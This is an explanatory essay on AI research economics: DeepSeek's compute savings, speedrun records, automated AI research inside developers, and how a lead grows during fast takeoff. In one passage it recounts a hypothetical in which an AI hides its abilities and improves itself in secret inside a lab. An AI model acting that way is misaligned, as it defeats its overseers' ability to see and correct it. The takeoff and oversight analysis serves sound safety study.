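A developer might also prefer to use its best model itself. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. The company's own researchers could then be the most valuable users of a new model. They would benefit from partial abilities, as customers do, so progress inside the company might stay gradual. Outsiders, however, would see only the accumulated result.

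Anthropic couldn't easily stop selling its new models for long, though. Its purchase commitments and leases equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, based on the total in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). It will therefore probably need much higher sales to pay them when they come due.

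## Efficiency gains by developers with little compute

If AI research works like an efficient market, a developer with little compute should rarely find a huge saving that richer rivals have missed. It may be first with some improvement, but its costs should stay close to the existing trend, and rivals should either copy the improvement quickly or turn out to have it already. If research is inefficient, poorer developers should sometimes get far ahead of the trend with methods anyone could have used.

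The best-known case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. In December 2024 it released V3, an open language model that performed about as well as the leading American models on many tests. DeepSeek said training V3 cost $5.6 million. The next month it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, apparently because investors thought developers would need fewer chips.

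### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). Its design, called a mixture of experts, divides most of the network into separate groups of parameters, the experts. A small router picks 8 of the 256 experts to process each token. The number of calculations depends mainly on the parameters in use, so V3 needs about one-eighteenth as many per token as an ordinary network of the same size. The efficiency gain is smaller than 18-fold, because such a network would probably perform better.

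In mixture-of-experts models, routers tend to send nearly everything to a few experts, which leaves the rest untrained. Earlier designs penalized the model for uneven use, but a large penalty made the model worse. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek instead adjusted each expert's chance of selection, lowering it when the expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was underloaded.

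Developers can also save memory. A transformer writing a reply stores information about every earlier token to avoid recalculating it, and in a long conversation this can fill a chip's memory. Earlier methods reduced the load by making different parts of the network share the stored information, but *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that those models didn't perform as well. DeepSeek instead stores a compressed version and expands it when needed. Its V3 model keeps 576 numbers per token in each layer, whereas the standard method would keep 32,768. This mainly makes the model cheaper to run.

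DeepSeek also did most of V3's training calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed. Eight bits can represent only 256 values. If one number in a large group is far bigger than the others, rounding destroys most of the detail in the rest. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an extreme value reduced the precision of only its own group, and kept the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

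R1's saving came from reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version, R1-Zero, which wrote 16 answers to each question. A program then checked the result of a math problem or ran the model's code against tests. Each answer's score was

(reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so correct answers score about +1.7 and wrong ones about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones. The usual method needs a second network, about as large as the first, to predict rewards, but this one uses the group average instead. Training R1-Zero also doesn't require human-written examples of good reasoning.

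R1-Zero's score on a competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9% after about 5.3 million answers. The finished R1, which also learned from about 800,000 worked examples, scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1.

### What the $5.6 million leaves out

Training V3 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek multiplied this by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get a cost of $5.576 million. Training R1 added only $294,000. The V3 figure excludes salaries and, as the V3 report states, earlier research and experiments. Bank of America called the figure "misleading" because of these omissions, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

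The omitted costs are probably much larger than the figure. If V3's final training took 9.6% of DeepSeek's research compute, the same share as OpenAI's final runs took in 2024, that research compute would have cost about $58 million in total. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the family that includes the H100 and H800), but press reports said it had 50,000, worth around $1 billion.

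The number of GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to estimate the total from the model's size and the amount of training text, and gets about 2.5 million, 10% less than DeepSeek reported. However, the formulas don't predict how good the model should be.

### Whether V3 was ahead of the trend

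In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei denied that DeepSeek's V3 was a unique breakthrough. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance was falling about fourfold a year. Nine to twelve months before V3, Anthropic, which he runs, had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for "a few $10M's". By the time of V3, a model as good as Sonnet should therefore have cost a third to a quarter as much. Amodei thought V3 was somewhat worse than Sonnet, a gap he equated with a factor of two in compute, so even an eightfold saving would have been normal.

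He didn't give Sonnet's exact cost, but a few possible figures show how much it matters. The table assumes the two models were a year apart.

| Assumed cost of Sonnet | V3 was cheaper by | If V3 was worse by a factor of two | If V3 was equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.6 times | 7 months behind trend | 1 month behind |
| $30 million | 5.4 times | 3 months behind | 3 months ahead |
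| $50 million | 9 times | 1 month ahead | 7 months ahead |

Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, since he was defending both his company's position and American export controls on chips. But his conclusion doesn't depend much on trusting him. If costs were falling only threefold a year, the most favorable case in the table would put V3 a year ahead, which is impressive for a small company but far less than many years of progress.

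The stock market's reaction is harder to explain. DeepSeek had published V3's cost a month before Nvidia's shares fell. If that cost alarmed investors, they had overlooked public information for weeks, contrary to the semi-strong form of the efficient-market hypothesis. R1 was newer, but Amodei thought it essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1.

### Which methods rivals already had

Most of DeepSeek's savings built on published work. In 2017, Google researchers described a mixture of experts for language models. The French company Mistral released one in late 2023 that used 13 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters at a time (*Assembly of Experts*, 2025).

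Meta is the best example of a rich developer that hadn't adopted the mixture-of-experts design. Its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, used all 405 billion parameters for every token and took about 30.8 million GPU hours to train on H100s, 11 times as many as V3. Meta knew about mixtures of experts but chose a simpler design to keep training stable. It switched to a mixture of experts with Llama 4, released in April 2025, four months after V3. That is a short time to design and train a new family of models, so Meta had probably decided to switch before it saw V3.

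Eight-bit training was also publicly known. Nvidia had built support for it into the H100, and several groups had published methods. DeepSeek said, however, that it was the first to show that 8-bit training worked on an extremely large model. Nvidia had also announced that its next chips would support scaling numbers in small groups.

In reinforcement learning, DeepSeek followed OpenAI, which had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1. OpenAI had kept its training method secret, so it's less clear whether it also knew that a model could learn to reason from checkable answers alone, as R1-Zero did. A commenter on *dario amodei on deepseek and export controls* asked whether this had been obvious to the large laboratories.

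DeepSeek's compressed memory, introduced with V2 in May 2024, is the most likely example of something richer rivals had missed. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of how fast chips can run language models, finds that it needs dramatically less memory than the method in Meta's Llama models. Amodei, who could compare it with Anthropic's own methods, singled out DeepSeek's handling of this memory as particularly innovative. Others started to copy it. By February 2025, *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) had proposed a way to add it to existing language models, and in July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot used it in Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. Copying took about a year, even though DeepSeek had published the details and given away the model.

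Amodei also wrote that every frontier developer regularly finds ways to get the same performance from less compute. Most of these methods cut compute by a factor of about 1.2, some by about 2, and a very few by about 10. At his fourfold yearly rate, these savings are worth about 7 weeks, 6 months and 20 months of progress. If he is right, even the best single discoveries at the frontier are worth less than two years of progress. He listed no examples, though, and outsiders can't check what a developer says about its own secrets.

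### Training on rivals' answers

DeepSeek may also have saved money by training on answers from OpenAI's models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this, which OpenAI's terms forbid. DeepSeek says in the R1 paper that V3's initial training used ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but says it didn't intentionally include such text in the last phase of that training.

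This dispute affects how we should interpret V3's performance more than its cost per token. Using a mixture of experts and 8-bit numbers saves the same amount of computation whoever wrote the training text. But if V3 performed well partly because it learned from the answers of a rival's model, its low cost overstates how much DeepSeek's engineers discovered, because the rival paid to develop that model.

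### Gains that rich developers didn't need

A rich developer may pass up an efficiency gain that would help it little. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, made to comply with American export controls. V3's experts were spread over many chips, and moving data between them would have taken about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek wrote software that did both at once, which nearly halved the time each step would have taken. A company with faster links spends less time waiting for data, so it has less reason to write such software.

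DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was getting advanced chips, not money. Amodei thought export controls weren't the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations. He estimated that the chips it reportedly owned put it within a factor of two or three of the major American developers. Both could be partly right, because DeepSeek may have owned plenty of chips that were awkward to use together.

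Scarcity can't easily explain why a rich developer would neglect a more general saving. Such a saving costs about the same to find whatever a company's size, so it is worth most to the company that spends most on training. As Amodei pointed out, developers use what they save to train better models rather than to spend less, so even a company with plenty of money should want it, unless its best engineers could do something even more valuable with the time. (A startup that can't afford the full training run at all may still be more desperate for the saving, and may look harder.)

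A field can thus be efficient and still neglect a workaround for slow links. It is harder to reconcile efficiency with using a memory-intensive design for a year after someone had published a better one, especially at a company that runs its models for hundreds of millions of people.

### The nanoGPT contest

Developers with little compute have also found large efficiency gains. Since 2024, programmers have competed to see who can train a small language model fastest to a fixed level of accuracy on eight H100s. The model is about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Entrants publish their code, so each can start from the current record.

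| Date | Record | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 2024 | 45 minutes | – |
| January 2025 | 3 minutes | 15 times |
| About October 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 19 times |
| 2026 | About 1.5 minutes | About 30 times |

The first fifteenfold improvement came from 21 changes, averaging about 14% each, that affected nearly every part of the model and its training. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record then stayed near three minutes until July 2025, when it began to fall again, partly through improvements that nobody had published elsewhere. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach finds that most records in a second contest, for a model about three times as large, were also modest improvements on the previous one.

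This is close to Hanson's picture of progress as the sum of many small innovations, but the contest's design makes that result likely. A 90-second run costs about 60 cents, based on a figure Simon Willison (2026) relays of $73 for about three hours on eight H100s. Entrants can therefore test and publish a tiny improvement within a day. They also can't use a method that works only in very large models.

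Many of the changes behind the thirtyfold gain in two years applied ideas from the years since GPT-2 to an old design, so the gain doesn't mean that large developers had overlooked a factor of thirty. Gundlach therefore spreads it over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, which gives about 1.6-fold a year. He also warns that some of the tricks suit only this contest. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, has said that some of the tricks probably won't work in larger models.

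At least one of the contest's discoveries did work in much larger models. Muon, a method that Jordan and others developed for adjusting a network's parameters during training, helped set records in 2024. Moonshot tested it on larger models, reported in early 2025 that it needed only about half as much compute as the standard method, and then used a version of it to train Kimi K2. Every large developer had a strong reason to look for such a saving, and the decisive early tests had cost only a few dollars each. Some may have had a secret equivalent, but any that didn't had missed an easy gain. Even so, a twofold gain in efficiency amounts to only about six months of progress at Amodei's rate.

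Small gains can take a lot of compute to find once people have searched thoroughly. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reported on two AI systems that spent two weeks on a version of the contest in which entrants can change little besides the training method. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 chip-hours, the better one had cut the number of training steps by 2%, from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930.

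### Chinese open models in 2026

Other Chinese companies, such as Z.ai and Moonshot, now offer strong open models too, so DeepSeek's success wasn't a single lucky result. But if Chinese developers had been finding large gains that American developers kept missing, they should have caught up or taken the lead. Instead, the best Chinese models were still about seven months behind on Epoch AI's index in June 2026.

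Staying that close with so much less compute still needs an explanation. Z.ai and MiniMax spent roughly $360 million on research compute. All of their final training runs together accounted for between $44 million and $81 million of that, less than a fifth of the estimated cost of xAI's Grok 4 alone.

Suppose the leader's compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so that its effective compute grows ninefold. A follower seven months behind has 3.6 times less effective compute than the leader. If it also has ten times less actual compute, its algorithms must be about 2.8 times as efficient as the leader's.

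Part of that advantage may not be real. Benchmarks can overstate the abilities of followers' models, and training on a rival's answers can raise a model's score without any improvement in algorithms. Leaders also put only a fraction of their compute into any one model, so the compute gap between comparable models may be less than tenfold. But even if Chinese developers had found the whole 2.8-fold improvement themselves, it would equal only about 11 months of algorithmic progress at the rate of threefold per year.

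## Whether automated AI research inside one developer escapes competition

A developer that wants to do more research normally has to sell products, hire people and talk to other researchers, and rivals learn from all of this. It needs outsiders much less once its own AI can do the research and engineering that produce better AI. Suppose its chips can run 10,000 automated researchers, which find a way to do their work with half the computation. The same chips can now run 20,000, which look for further savings. The developer hasn't hired anybody, sold anything or published a paper, so its rivals have had little chance to notice or copy the gain.

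Progress inside the company should still speed up gradually, because weak automated researchers are useful before strong ones exist. But rivals can't copy partial gains they don't know about.

Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, expected AI to change AI research almost as soon as it could, because regulation would slow it less there than in the rest of the economy. He also thought a developer might prefer improving its best AI to selling it. He gave about a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity while its economic impact was still below $3 trillion a year. One reason he didn't give a higher chance was that automating only about 6% of cognitive work would be enough to reach $3 trillion.

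### A slow start or a threshold

Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, and that the mediocre AI will take over from human researchers at about the pace they had already set. Suppose people improve AI by 10 units a year, and AI's own contribution grows from 1 unit a year to 3 and eventually to 10. AI then contributes as much as people do, and progress is twice as fast as people alone could make it. Before any AI could contribute 100 units a year, an earlier version would have overtaken the researchers by contributing slightly more than 10.

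When Yudkowsky and Christiano went through the essay together, Yudkowsky objected that "before" might mean five days rather than five years. People took about 10,000 years to go from mediocre at improving their own thinking to barely able to build AI, which is almost no time on an evolutionary timescale. He thought the equivalent gap for AI might be a month, or even an hour.

Yudkowsky described, as one possibility among many, how an AI could improve itself inside a single company. A laboratory uses an AI to help build smaller AIs, then sets the next version to work on itself. The results are exciting, so the staff give it ten times as much computing power while they debate whether to tell anybody outside. It becomes much more general, realizes that it should hide its abilities, and keeps improving itself in secret. In this scenario, each version could have a close predecessor that no customer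 or rival had ever seen.

The disagreement is partly about how suddenly the feedback can strengthen. Suppose each improvement that people make lets AI find *k* more of the same size, each of those lets it find *k* more, and so on. The total number of improvements, including the original, is then 1 ÷ (1 − *k*). This is 2 when *k* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. When *k* reaches 1, the total has no limit. If *k* rises slowly, the developer will see its research become far more productive well before *k* reaches 1, but it will get no such warning if one redesign raises *k* from 0.5 to 1.1.

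Christiano doubts that a single innovation will let one developer escape competition. He expects AI to improve AI mostly as people do, by writing programs and running experiments, so other companies could copy the results as they copy today's research. If AI instead improved itself in ways that made sense only for its own design, copying would be much harder. So far the evidence favors Christiano, since AI systems that write code use the same languages and tools as human programmers.

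### When research speeds itself up

Feedback can also fade, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out when AI research would keep accelerating even if a developer added no more chips or employees. Many earlier models add all research effort into one total, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than one of the field's best scientists. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks that are all necessary.

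In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a chip does on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks faster, but people still have to do the rest and become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so they do less work on each. Research keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

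Tadepalli measures each with a "return". The efficiency return is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. In continuous growth rates, this gives

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

which is barely above the 1 that acceleration requires. The capability return concerns the limit that human-only tasks place on research, and the calculation is

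(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Here 1.93 is the yearly growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The 0.46 is the share of that growth from better software rather than more computing power. The 1.31 describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, and the 0.39 reflects how poorly one research task substitutes for another.

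These inputs are very uncertain. When Tadepalli varied them in 200,000 simulations, the efficiency return mostly fell between 0.45 and 2.52, and the capability return between 0.60 and 8.22. In 49% of the simulations, both returns exceeded 1, though he warns that this figure isn't the probability of runaway progress. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations. The rate of efficiency improvement accounted for more of the uncertainty than everything else combined, and estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

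A return slightly above 1 wouldn't cause a sudden explosion in progress. The table applies Tadepalli's equations to three of the estimates he compares, assuming that efficiency is the only limit, automated researchers never duplicate one another's work, and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Efficiency return | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for a 1,024-fold gain |
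|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | Takes 15% longer | 21 years |
| Tadepalli's central estimate | 1.07 | Takes 4% less time | 8 years |
| Language models | 1.89 | Takes 28% less time | 3.5 years |

The same gain would take 10.3 years with a return of 0.99 and 9.7 years with a return of 1.01. Crossing the threshold at 1 therefore changes very little for a decade. In a reactor, crossing the threshold matters at once because thousands of neutron generations can pass within minutes, whereas a round of AI research takes weeks or months. Yudkowsky's argument therefore holds only if rounds become much faster or an innovation raises the return far above 1.

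The model omits some factors that could change the answer in either direction. It doesn't limit the computing power for experiments, though such a limit might slow research even if automated researchers were plentiful. It also treats AI with better judgment than any human scientist as merely more efficient, and it never allows AI to take over every task.

### How much research AI does now

Anthropic has published the most detailed measurement so far of how much AI research is automated inside a developer. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) divides the company's model research and development into 378 kinds of task, weights them by the staff time they take, and rates how far AI has automated each. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its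 own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings task by task.

Other reports are more dramatic but less informative. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, but writing code is only part of research, and people still had to decide what the code should do. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern" capable of well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, although people still set its research priorities.

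If Claude's 26% of the work took no staff time and people did everything else at their usual speed, research would go 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Tadepalli's model allows tasks to substitute for one another to some extent, but with his central figures, even unlimited computing power would raise research output only about 2.2-fold. In 2023, Davidson guessed that automating 20% of the cognitive work in AI research would speed it up about 1.3 times, and automating 40% about 1.8 times. On all of these figures, the gain would be useful, but outsiders could easily miss it. The best score on Epoch AI's index has kept rising at roughly its usual rate.

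Anthropic's figures also give a reason to doubt that Tadepalli's capability return is safely above the threshold for lasting acceleration. His method implies that AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work each time METR's task length doubles, which has happened about every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, AI's share of Anthropic's research should have risen from almost nothing in February to about 70% in August, but it rose to only 26%. Using the actual rise in his formula gives a capability return of about 0.8 instead of 3.5, which is below the threshold. The comparison is very rough, because AI may be able to do a task before anyone trusts it to lead, and his method applies only to fairly long tasks.

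The share of work that AI does is also a poor measure of efficiency, which Tadepalli considers the likelier bottleneck. Davidson, in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, recommended that developers track how fast their software is improving, test whether AI can finish difficult research projects alone, and measure its effect on employees with surveys and randomized trials. Cunningham and colleagues, in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), focus on measuring the overall strength of the feedback. According to Tadepalli, their approach requires fewer assumptions than his but uses less historical data.

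The next stage could still be quick. Davidson gave a 30% chance that AI would go from being able to readily do 20% of AI research to being able to do all of it in less than three years, and a 70% chance that this would take less than ten. If Anthropic's ratings are roughly right, that period may have begun during 2026.

### How faster research multiplies a lead

A lead that is harmless at today's speed can become large when research speeds up. Suppose one developer is four calendar months ahead of another. If research at both companies becomes three times as fast, and the follower still reaches each stage four months after the leader, the lead equals 12 months of progress at today's speed. If research becomes ten times as fast, it equals 40 months.

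The lead grows further if only the leader speeds up. At three times normal speed, the leader makes 36 months of normal progress in a year, while a rival at normal speed makes 12. The original four-month lead grows to 28 months (4 + 36 − 12).

| Leader's speed | Rival follows four calendar months behind | Rival stays at normal speed for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 months | 4 months |
| 3 times normal | 12 months | 28 months |
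| 10 times normal | 40 months | 112 months |

Automated research could speed up the leading developer's progress without causing a jump in capabilities. At ten times normal speed, a year's improvement takes about five weeks, and the developer can still pass through every intermediate stage. Customers might see a jump, however, if the developer withheld its models for six months and then released five years of normal progress at once.

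*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) similarly describes a soft takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. A country that was 30 years ahead in the original would have had a great military advantage. A company could be equally far ahead with a lead of three years if the takeoff were 10 times faster, or less than four months if it were 100 times faster. The post's author had found an important flaw in one of his own earlier arguments on the subject. The comparison also has an obvious weakness, because knowledge might spread between companies much faster than it spread between countries in the 19th century.

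### What could close the gap

Rivals can automate their research too, and the leading companies already have similar models. If the follower automates soon after the leader, it avoids the huge gaps in the last column of the table. But if it only matches the leader's speed, the calendar lead stays constant. To catch up, the follower has to go faster than the leader or wait for the leader to reach diminishing returns. If the leader's research slowed from ten times normal speed to twice normal speed, a four-month lead would eventually equal 8 months of normal progress instead of 40.

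Leaks limit a developer's lead if rivals can use what they learn. If every important method reaches rivals within two months and they can adopt it immediately, a leader working at ten times normal speed can be at most 20 months of normal progress ahead. Much of this knowledge now spreads when researchers change jobs. Automated researchers don't move to competitors, and the people who supervise them may understand less of what they have found. Davidson also points out that new staff can take years to become useful at the frontier, so hiring may be too slow to help a rival that is already behind.

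Stealing the model itself would close the gap much faster, because the thief could run copies of it as a research staff if it had enough chips. Davidson wants developers to have strong information security and outside oversight in place by the time AI begins to accelerate AI research. Strong security would make theft by criminals or hostile governments less likely, but it would also protect the leader's advantage over its competitors.

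Limited computing power may prevent the most extreme leads. Suppose an improvement takes ten weeks, half spent on thinking and programming and half on waiting for experiments. Infinitely fast researchers would still need five weeks, so the pace of progress would only double. Automated researchers also use chips that could have run experiments or served customers. A developer can't quickly get more chips, since it orders most of them a year or more ahead. Rivals with similar numbers of chips should be able to stay fairly close if experiments are the main bottleneck. But if a few good ideas can replace thousands of experiments, chips will matter much less and a lead in automated research will matter more.

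Rivals also need to know that they are falling behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of a race, a company can secretly break an agreement to go slowly and build a lead before its work becomes public. The top speed is fixed in the model, but automated research could raise it. If the agreed speed were half the original top speed and the top speed rose tenfold, four months of secrecy would produce a lead of 4 × (10 − 0.5) = 38 months of progress at the original top speed.

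In the model, a disaster becomes possible when AI advances faster than safety, and it would end both companies' future profits. Fudenberg and Koh find that when this risk is moderate, the companies can keep to the slower pace only if each would soon find out that the other was racing. If detection takes too long, a company gains by racing in secret, even though the other will start racing when it finds out. If the risk is very low they race anyway, and if it is very high they can hold back however long detection takes. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside each company to report on models it hasn't released. Such reports would also help competition to work, because a developer that learned how fast a rival's automated research was going would at least know that there was something to find, as with the transistor.
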